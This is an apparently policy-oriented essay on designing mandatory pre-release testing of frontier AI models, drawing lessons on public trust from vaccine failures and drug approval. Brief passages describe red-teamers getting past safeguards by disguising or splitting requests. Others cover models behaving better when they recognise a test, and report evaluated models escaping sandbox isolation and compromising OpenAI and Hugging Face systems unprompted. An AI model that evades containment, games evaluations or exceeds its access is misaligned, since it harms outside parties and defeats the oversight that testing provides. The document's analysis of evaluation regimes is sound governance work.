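# How to design mandatory pre-release testing of AI models so that it keeps public trust after a failure

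## What a testing mandate does, and what it means for one to keep its legitimacy

Pre-release testing checks a finished or nearly finished AI model for serious dangers before the public can use it. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI companies already test their own models. A testing mandate adds a legal duty to have a model tested before release by someone other than the company that built it.

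The developer is the company that builds the model and wants to release it. The evaluator runs the tests or checks the developer's own, and may be a government unit, a private firm or a non-profit. The regulator is the public authority that requires the testing and acts on the results. A model has a pass when its results allow release.

No set of tests finds every danger, so a model that passed will sooner or later do serious harm, and people will then ask how much a pass means. Whether the mandate keeps public trust after that depends partly on choices that legislators and regulators make long before the harm occurs.

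### What evaluators look for

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, or on its own. An evaluator might have it attack a practice computer network or solve problems in laboratory work with a pathogen. Evaluators often want the safeguards weakened or switched off, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. The result is usually a judgement about whether the model has reached a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

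A model with a dangerous skill may still be suitable for release if the developer can prevent people from misusing that skill, so evaluators also test safeguards. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering harmful requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. Evaluators try to get past the safeguards, for instance by disguising a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless, and record how often they succeed and how much work it takes.

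Tests of behaviour check whether a model deceives its users, exceeds its permissions or evades monitoring when it has room to act. They are probably the hardest tests to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, has described model evaluation as a "new and rapidly evolving science", and a designer should take that into account.

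Once these results are in, someone still has to weigh the model's capabilities against its safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI's published procedure is one example. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with incident response and disclosure alongside.

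During research the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. Outside evaluators could raise objections before training ends if they had access to the developer's safety documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Ideally each document would be a safety case, a term from other safety-critical industries for a full, structured argument about risk that rests on evidence.

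Next, the developer's own staff start using the model. At this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) and monitors its behaviour closely. An outside evaluator who starts at this stage can study the model while it does real work. A legal duty that begins only at public release does not cover this period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with Californian and EU law in mind, does cover some internal use, because a model might circumvent oversight before any customer uses it.

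Outside evaluators usually get access later, shortly before release. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give models at this stage to two government evaluators, the UK institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are to assess the models and their safeguards. Evaluators have little time at this stage. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to share new models for up to 30 days before wider release. Evaluators who started earlier would have more time, but the model's safeguards might not exist yet. Those who start late see roughly what the public will get, but at the point when delay hurts the developer most.

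The release decision comes next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision. All of them answer to the company. After release, an evaluator can test the model again as users find new uses for it and the developer updates it.

### Voluntary testing, mandatory testing and licensing

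An outside evaluator can give evidence to the people who decide whether to release a model, or a law can take that decision away from them. Testing regimes differ in whether the developer must submit to testing and whether it may release the model after a bad result.

| Type of regime | Must the developer submit to testing? | May it release after a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | No | Yes |
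| Mandatory testing without a veto | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing | Yes | Only if the regulator approves |

Voluntary testing can reach a long way. By May 2026 every major US frontier developer took part in pre-release evaluations and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The same article describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create mandatory testing without a veto: a frontier developer would have to engage a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. (The licence there belongs to the auditor. In a licensing regime, as with new medicines, the product itself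 needs permission.)

A government can also stop a model without a testing mandate. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations counted for little. So the United States has done a good deal of testing and has intervened forcefully at least once, but the two were only weakly connected, and much of a mandate's purpose is to tie interventions to test results.

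By December 2026 the federal scheme was still voluntary. The White House had finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September six companies signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Several bills before Congress would go further. Some states, including California, and the European Union already had various binding duties.

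### What counts as a failure

A failure here means serious harm caused by a model that had passed its required tests. Two other kinds of event resemble it but need different remedies.

One kind of failure is harm done by a model that nobody had to test, for example because it fell below the legal threshold or came from a developer outside the law's reach. Such harm points to a gap in coverage but gives little evidence about the quality of the tests.

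The other kind of failure is harm done during a test. While OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents had no instruction to target Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. Because no evaluator had vouched for these models, such incidents are evidence about containment rather than about whether a pass can be trusted.

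The public may not distinguish between these three kinds of event, so a regulator should expect blame for all of them. The United States has had no federal testing mandate for AI models, and therefore no failure of one in this sense, so most evidence about the aftermath has to come from products with a longer history of mandatory approval, such as drugs and aircraft.

### Trust and trustworthiness

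Trust here means people's willingness to rely on the testing regime. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, distinguishes it sharply from trustworthiness, which consists of an institution's own honesty, reliability, competence and suitable motives. No institution can produce trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. Their trust often doesn't match the institution's trustworthiness. O'Neill's examples are the professionals who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine out of misplaced fear, exposing children to measles.

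O'Neill argues that audit serves two purposes. It gives institutions a reason to behave well, and it gives people without expertise some evidence for deciding whom to rely on. A system can achieve the first and fail at the second. She observes that Britain and other countries spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability while polls generally recorded falling trust. She thinks this was partly due to real malpractice and partly due to institutions' habit of issuing information that outsiders cannot use. Her lecture offers no controlled test of this explanation, and declining trust surely has other causes. Still, her point applies directly to AI testing. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI's work may be excellent, but hospitals and voters have little means of judging it without those assessments.

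A testing regime can therefore fail by keeping trust it does not deserve. Suppose a model that passed does serious harm, the regulator conceals that its evaluators skipped a test, and the public goes on believing in the system. Banks and power companies would keep installing models, relying on a worthless pass, and developers would have less reason to fix anything. O'Neill considers audit not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. A regulator that treats public confidence as its target will also be tempted to hide bad news, which makes the eventual discovery worse. The regime must aim for trust it deserves, which includes losing some of that trust when its tests were poor.

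### Legitimacy

A testing regime has legitimacy when the public accepts that it is entitled to make its decisions and makes them properly, even when one turns out badly. This follows the most widely used definition, from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which defines legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, keeps the idea of perceived appropriateness but drops "desirable" because the word invites confusion with status and reputation.

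That review also describes Hirsch and Andrews's distinction between two kinds of challenge. In a performance challenge, critics accept an organisation's purpose but complain that it has not delivered, as in "The evaluators missed this." In a value challenge, they deny that the organisation should exist, as in "The testing was always a favour to the big companies." Better tests will not answer a value challenge. Legitimacy matters most when a performance challenge could become a value challenge because, as Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977, it protects an organisation from immediate punishment for uneven technical performance. It can protect a bad regulator too. Deephouse and colleagues consider organisations that people take for granted more secure than those that have just passed an active inspection. Nobody yet takes AI testing for granted, so a new regime will have less of this protection.

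The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that much of an authority's legitimacy comes from fair procedure. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he lists the components as voice and neutrality in how an authority decides, and trust and respect in how it treats people. He had earlier tested voice and neutrality in experiments reported in *Governing amid Diversity*. He asked 502 people in the San Francisco Bay Area to imagine a congressional committee considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions, and varied whether the committee represented all points of view, whether it held open hearings, and what it recommended. Balance and open hearings each made people more willing to vote for a candidate who backed the committee's decision, apart from the effect of agreeing with it. Agreement had a much larger effect. Its F statistic, which compares the variation a factor accounts for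 with the unexplained variation, was about 80, against 7 for balance and 9 for hearings. A second experiment, on job training for African Americans, showed the same pattern.

A survey in the same article is more encouraging. Tyler found that people who saw Congress as neutral tended to feel more obliged to obey federal law (a standardised weight of 0.33). Believing that Congress's decisions favoured people like themselves did not predict this sense of obligation (0.08, too small to distinguish from zero).

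This evidence concerns Congress and contested policies, and nobody in the experiments had suffered from a product that an authority had approved. The strongest influence in Tyler's experiments was whether people liked the outcome. After an AI failure nearly everyone will dislike it, so that influence will work against the regulator. Fair procedure seems likely to soften the loss of trust, but a designer should not count on it to do more.

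### Four measures of success

Tyler distinguishes what people think of an authority, what they feel obliged to do, and what they do. A regulator that wants to know how a failure has affected its testing regime should pay most attention to what people do, which it can observe in four places.

The first sign that a mandate has kept its legitimacy is that hospitals, banks and ordinary users still treat a pass as a reason to use a model. Their choices are better evidence than a poll, though people sometimes keep using a product because they have no alternative.

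How developers submit their models shows how far they are complying. A company may keep submitting its models but hand them over late, limit evaluators' access or contest every request in court. If the scheme is voluntary, it can leave instead.

A testing law can stop working without being repealed. A legislature can leave the statute in place but underfund the body that carries it out, and an executive can ignore that body. CAISI, which has no statute of its own, shows how easily a testing body can be weakened. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head after four days in April 2026, and in May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its testing agreements. CAISI's funding for the year was about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the UK institute's.

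The remaining measure is whether the regime catches the next problem. It is the only one of the four that bears directly on trustworthiness, and the hardest to observe, because prevented harms leave no victims to count. The number of flaws that evaluators find before release is a partial substitute. Transformer notes that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. A low count could mean safe models, weak testing or unpublished findings, so a regulator would need to know how hard the evaluators had looked. If the first three measures hold up after a failure and this one does not, trust in the regime is unearned.

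## What makes people keep or withdraw trust after an approved product does harm

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from vaccines. Officials vouch for them to people who cannot check for themselves, and several vaccines have done harm after passing the required tests. In two of the cases below, researchers measured public confidence before and after.

The public's reaction depends partly on how many people were hurt and partly on why people think the harm happened. A competence failure is one the public attributes to error or the limits of knowledge, while an integrity failure is one it attributes to concealment, conflict of interest or bad faith. The same event can become either, depending on what people come to believe about its cause.

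### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine used killed virus. In April 1955 researchers at the University of Michigan announced that it worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California, still contained live virus. *Vaccine Hesitancy* notes that these batches had passed mandatory safety tests.

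About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine over ten days, and around 120,000 of the doses were contaminated. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Infected children exposed about 100,000 people in their households, so some of those who fell ill had never had the vaccine. Other accounts also give ten deaths, but with 200 people left paralysed or disabled. Estimates of all infections range from 40,000, in *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden*, to more than 70,000.

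The source was fairly easy to trace. Paralysis typically began in the injected arm, which is less common in natural polio, and the early cases were all linked to Cutter's vaccine. Federal officials had that vaccine withdrawn in late April, then halted all polio vaccination in early May while they inspected each manufacturer. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, Treanor (2006) lists several causes, including that manufacturers did not completely understand the process used to kill the virus.

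The programme survived, and killed vaccine remained in wide use in the United States until a live vaccine, licensed in 1961, replaced it. Falling polio numbers strengthened public acceptance of vaccines in general. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also traces later distrust of the drug industry to Cutter, which a court eventually ordered to pay damages. These claims about public attitudes are historians' judgements rather than survey results. Parents in 1955 also had a strong reason to forgive, because polio could paralyse or kill their children and the vaccine was the only protection against it.

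### Dengvaxia, 2017

In April 2016 the Philippine Department of Health began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a sometimes fatal disease spread by mosquitoes. More than 830,000 children received at least one of the three doses before the programme stopped.

The trials had produced a warning sign before approval. Vaccinated children aged two to five went to hospital with dengue somewhat more often than unvaccinated ones, though the difference could have been chance. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) explains that the data could not yet show whether the danger came from being young or from never having had dengue. Regulators licensed the vaccine for children aged nine and over, who showed no excess risk. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi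 Pasteur, reanalysed the trials with a new blood test and announced that the vaccine protected people who had already had dengue but raised the risk of severe disease in those who had not.

The programme probably still did much more good than harm. Flasche and colleagues assumed that 15% of the vaccinated children had never had dengue, and applied the trial results to the whole group. They estimated that over five years the vaccine would prevent about ten severe cases for each one it caused. This estimate is rough, partly because more than half of the children had received only one or two doses, while nearly everyone in the trials had three. The trial results were also imprecise for participants aged 9 to 16 who had never had dengue. The confidence interval for their risk of severe disease after vaccination ranged from half to twelve times the risk without it.

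Public confidence still collapsed. Heidi Larson and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in the Philippines in 2018 and compared their answers with a 2015 survey. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective fell from 82% to 22%. The questions were about vaccines in general, so the loss of confidence extended well beyond the dengue vaccine. Some people who no longer strongly agreed may still have agreed. The surveys were also three years apart, but it is hard to think of another event that would explain such a large drop.

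Vaccination rates fell too, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed in 2019. Fortune reports that coverage was already dangerously low before the Dengvaxia scare, so the scare was not the only cause. By late 2019 confidence had risen again but was still below its 2015 level, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*.

Officials' actions in between seem to have made things a good deal worse. Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, interviewed 19 policymakers who worked on vaccination. A new government, which had taken office after the programme began, suspended the vaccine in December 2017 and banned it in February 2019. Some officials claimed that children had died because a corrupt previous government adopted it. The Public Attorney's Office investigated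 one child's death with a televised autopsy, although estimates like those of Flasche and colleagues cannot show whether the vaccine caused any particular case. Health Department doctors often could not answer in public because of legal investigations or a lack of information. The department set up hotlines and gave vaccinated children priority in government hospitals. Several of the policymakers thought that clear messages would have prevented some of the uproar.

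These witnesses had careers in vaccination and some reason to blame politicians and the press. The lead author and the interviewers worked for the Health Department's research institute, which had taken part in a Dengvaxia trial, though none of the researchers had worked on it. But Larson, an outsider, gave VOA a similar account. She said the announcement was an opportunity to attack the previous government, and the quarrel then spread to other vaccines.

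LSHTM contrasts the Philippines with countries that just updated their guidelines and labels. The comparison is weaker than it looks because only the Philippines and Brazil had used Dengvaxia in public vaccination programmes, so most other governments had few worried parents to respond to.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause, 2021

On 13 April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six of about 6.8 million recipients had developed a rare, severe blood clot in the brain. The agencies said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution", as the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2021) reported. They reviewed the cases and lifted the pause ten days later.

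The Johnson & Johnson vaccine lost a lot of support after the U.S. pause. *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?* (Jacobson, 2021) collected the polls. In YouGov's, the share who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%, while the shares for Pfizer's and Moderna's stayed near 60%. Among unvaccinated people who were unsure about vaccination, willingness to take Johnson & Johnson's fell from 33% to 17% in a week, according to SurveyMonkey's *Poll*. Yet most people approved of the agencies' decision. In an Axios/Ipsos poll, 91% had heard of the pause, and 88% of those called it responsible.

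Researchers disagree about whether the pause put people off COVID-19 vaccination altogether. The Kaiser Family Foundation found that among people not yet ready to be vaccinated, worry about serious side effects rose from 70% in March to 81% in April. But YouGov's weekly polls of all adults found that the share who were unsure or unwilling fell from 40% to 32% over a month. The results differ partly because the two figures cover different groups. Keen people were getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group, so those who remained would have looked more hesitant each week even if nobody had changed their mind.

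One way round this is to survey the same people twice. *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (Northwestern University, 2021) went back to 1,143 unvaccinated people surveyed before the pause and found stable attitudes, with a slight shift in favour of vaccination. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed different people each day, but had answers from 56,193 unvaccinated adults. Hesitancy was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off.

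Daily vaccinations did fall by about 13% in a week, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million, according to Advisory Board (2021). In a Stanford honours thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, Kohler (2022) estimates that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June. That estimate depends on a model of how many people would otherwise have come forward, at a time when more than half of adults had already had a dose and demand was running out anyway. Europe provides a better comparison, since some countries paused the similar AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. Vageesh Jain and Paula Lorgelly compared the two groups in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* and found no significant difference in overall uptake. The American pause probably had a small effect on total vaccination, but a moderate one is hard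 to rule out.

The American agencies gave an answer within ten days, but an open-ended suspension can go much worse. In June 2013, after reports of side effects, Japan's health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. *Mapping global trends* reports that coverage fell from around 70% among people born between 1994 and 1998 to 0.6% among those born in 2000. Coverage would have fallen somewhat even without any loss of trust, since fewer families take up a vaccine that the government has stopped recommending.

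### Prior distrust and politics

People who already distrusted the authorities tended to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause as further evidence against them. Salmon and colleagues told respondents about the pause and asked how it affected their trust in the system for monitoring vaccine safety. Among those who trusted the CDC, 47% said their trust had gone up and 13% said it had gone down. Among those who did not, 19% said it had gone up and 52% said it had gone down. Republicans and people in rural areas were also more likely to say that the news made them less willing to get vaccinated.

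The researchers measured trust in the CDC after the pause, in the same survey, so some people may have stopped trusting it because of the pause. But many of them probably already distrusted it, and a regulator should be careful about assuming their anger is a response to its latest decision. It would be useful to record people's trust and party affiliation before anything goes wrong, then survey the same people again afterwards, but few researchers have done this for regulators. Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of twelve studies of the American and European pauses, found plenty of evidence on attitudes to vaccines but too little on trust in regulators to draw a conclusion.

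In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic offered a more general explanation, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He had asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers, and bad news changed it more than good news did. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later found the same imbalance overall in British attitudes to genetically modified food, but how strongly news affected people depended on what they already thought of the technology. That fits the divided reaction to the pause, because people who trusted the CDC could take a safety scare as a sign that the safety system was working.

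Politics worked differently in the Philippines, where the government had a rival to blame. Any testing regime that outlasts one administration runs the same risk, because if a model passes under one president and does harm under the next, the new administration may gain more from calling the approval corrupt than from defending the evaluators.

### Error and dishonesty in experiments

Real cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of motive. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes a laboratory experiment that isolated it. The participants, all students, played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. In the video, the recruiter mentioned a report that the candidate had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had filed it incorrectly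 on purpose. She then either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

A pilot study with 71 other students measured the effect of the accusation alone, with no proof offered. On a seven-point scale, willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the accusation was ignorance, and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it was dishonesty. Willingness to take a risk on her, a more general measure, fell equally after both accusations.

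In the first main experiment, with 200 participants, a candidate accused of ignorance scored higher for hiring after apologising (4.56) than after denying it (4.22), but one accused of dishonesty scored higher after denying it (4.45) than after apologising (3.57). Kim and colleagues argue that people judge skill and honesty differently. People take a single success as good evidence of skill, because incompetent people rarely manage one, and give little weight to a single mistake, because skilled people make them too. They give little weight to honest behaviour, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but take one dishonest act as a sign of dishonest character. An apology for a mistake therefore admits something forgivable, while an apology for dishonesty confirms people's suspicion that the candidate is dishonest. Fuoli et al. report that later experiments on trust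 between individuals found the same pattern.

A regulator should not take this as advice to deny everything, because denials get found out. In the second experiment, with 444 participants, the state accountancy board investigated and announced whether the candidate was guilty. These are the average ratings, out of seven, when it found that she was:

| Accusation | Her response | Rating of her integrity | Willingness to hire her |
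|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax rules | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Did not know the tax rules | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

The second row matters most for a testing regime. A candidate who made an honest mistake and then lied about it got the same integrity rating as one who deliberately cheated a tax authority, because her denial turned a competence failure into an integrity failure. An evaluator who misses a dangerous capability and then insists that the tests were sound takes the same risk.

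The hiring results are less clear. Participants were almost as willing to hire a candidate who admitted deliberate misfiling as one who admitted ignorance, so on this measure her honesty mattered much more than what she had done. The board's ruling may have blurred the difference, because both versions used the word "malfeasance", which suggests wrongdoing even where the accusation was ignorance.

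These findings about a candidate for a tax accounting job may not apply to a public agency. The participants had no history with the candidate and had suffered no harm from her. Kim and colleagues note that organisations can respond in ways an individual cannot, such as dismissing staff or creating new oversight, but they did not test these responses. Even the best response in the first experiment left participants less willing to hire the candidate than the pilot group had been at the start.

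### Candour and its price

A regulator's honesty about a product's faults may also make people less willing to use it. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people any more willing to be vaccinated.

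Salmon and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Nearly half of the unvaccinated people in their survey said that the information about the pause made them less willing to take Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. But among all respondents, 34% said their trust in the safety monitoring system had increased and 40% said it had not changed. An agency that judges its candour by vaccine uptake over the next month will conclude that being candid was a mistake.

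Candid disclosure should also include numbers. The CDC's web page on the pause mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the page's text to two groups of unvaccinated adults and asked them to guess how many reports there were. There were six, but 69% of the group that excluded people keen on vaccination guessed a hundred or more, as did 47% of the other group. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, not a representative sample, but the error is so large that the point probably holds more widely. People who read that evaluators found "limited" risks in a model may similarly misjudge how large those risks are.

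### Whom the public wants to test AI

Most Americans support outside testing of AI models, and party makes little difference. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, in which 89% favoured making developers "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models. The same share supported independent review before deployment, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. Four in five would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

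Support on this scale often shrinks when people have to choose between options, but it held up fairly well in a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In that poll, 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% release without testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

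The polls are less clear about who people want to run the tests. In 2025 Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release. The pollster AIPI (2026) asked about a federal effort "to let government experts test the most advanced AI models before release", and described the tests as covering national security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Someone could easily say yes to both questions, because neither made respondents choose between a government unit and a private auditor.

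Americans strongly support AI oversight, but relatively few trust their government to provide it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The global average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in spring 2025, and 78% rated the importance of oversight at six or more out of ten. When asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". The paper interprets this answer as having no opinion, though it could equally express distrust of every option listed. Among people who did pick an institution, more than half chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership. The question was about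 running AI systems rather than testing them, so it is indirect evidence about trust in evaluators.

An American testing mandate would therefore have a popular purpose but be run by an institution that most people doubt. Because this distrust predates any federal mandate, a regulator that wants to know how much trust it lost after a failure will need its own measurement from before the failure.

### How far the vaccine evidence carries over

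Unlike most people who took these vaccines, or their parents, many victims of an AI failure will have had no say in using the product that harmed them. If a criminal uses a model that passed its tests to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model or heard of it. The nearest parallel is the family members who caught polio from a child who had received Cutter's vaccine.

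Parents who lose trust in a vaccine can refuse the next dose for their child, and health officials will see this in the uptake figures. But people can't opt out of exposure to other people's AI models, so some of their fear will probably turn into political pressure for a ban or for new people in charge. A regulator that watches only usage may not notice this until late.

Blame will also be harder to assign. The American agencies could say that six recipients out of 6.8 million had developed a clot. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators may have to work out how much the model contributed compared with the attacker's own skill or a rival model, and there is no obvious denominator for calculating a rate of harm. In the Philippines, doctors could not tell which cases the vaccine had caused, and the public and the press widely blamed it for dengue deaths among vaccinated children. When the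 cause is uncertain, people may believe whoever tells the most dramatic story. However, an AI-assisted attack usually has a human culprit, who may draw some of the anger away from the evaluators.

Fear of the disease helped trust in vaccines recover, but AI has no close equivalent to that fear. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, according to Stanford HAI, so the public may be less patient with a failed AI model than parents were with the polio programme. The findings on motive and candour seem more likely to apply to AI, because they concern how people judge someone who has let them down, which depends less on the product.

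### A working hypothesis

The amount of harm does not explain the three outcomes. Polio vaccination continued after Cutter's vaccine killed ten people, but confidence in all vaccines collapsed after Dengvaxia, which probably prevented far more severe disease than it caused. Official silence and accusations of corruption plausibly explain the difference, and the laboratory results on false denials support this explanation.

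It is far from proven that concealment and conflicts of interest damage trust in a testing regime more than error does. The Philippines in 2017 had social media and a change of government, which would have made any failure harder to survive. The Cutter case also involved more than error. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, saw monkeys become paralysed after she tested samples of the company's vaccine on them, but the vaccine was licensed despite her warning. If parents had known that in May 1955, the vaccination programme might have had a harder time. Boeing's 737 MAX and the painkiller Vioxx are stronger tests, because in both the public argument was mainly about what a company knew and whom it told. Until those cases are weighed, a designer can treat the claim as a working hypothesis.

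## Stating what a pass means

If people think a pass promises more than it does, a regulator can look dishonest after a failure even if it hid nothing. The regulator can reduce that risk by stating in advance what a pass covers and how often a dangerous model is likely to get through. Drug approval is a useful guide because researchers have measured how people misunderstand it and how much a short explanation helps.

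### What people read into drug approval

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 US adults from a national research panel for *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. They found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

An FDA review team leader wrote that the sleeping pill Rozerem had an effect "of marginal clinical significance". The FDA approved the drug anyway, and its official label did not mention this doubt, according to *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013).

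The 2011 survey was also a randomised trial. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. They also chose between two heartburn drugs, one new and one approved eight years earlier. Some read no explanation. Others read a short warning, such as "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs", and a third group read a warning plus advice on what to ask for. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties* (2011) gives the fuller results:

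| Response | No explanation | Warning | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for that drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Thought the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

One sentence about uncertainty changed many people's choices, and adding advice on what to do about it had almost no further effect. But the choices were hypothetical, and nearly half of those who read the warning about new drugs still didn't choose the older drug. A clear statement of what a pass means will therefore reduce misreading but not eliminate it.

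Even people with a strong reason to understand approval disagree about what it means. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American breast cancer patients. Many thought approval meant that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, while others thought it meant that the drug helps most people or is better than the standard treatment. The sample is too small to show how common each belief is. People have had much less time to get used to official testing of AI models, so they will probably misread a pass at least as often.

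### Problems after approval are normal

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and an FDA safety communication. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one event. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

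Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the drug usually stayed on sale and doctors learned something new about it. Events were about twice as common among drugs that received accelerated approval, which relies on early or indirect signs of benefit, and among those approved close to the agency's deadline. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, perhaps because they were easier cases.

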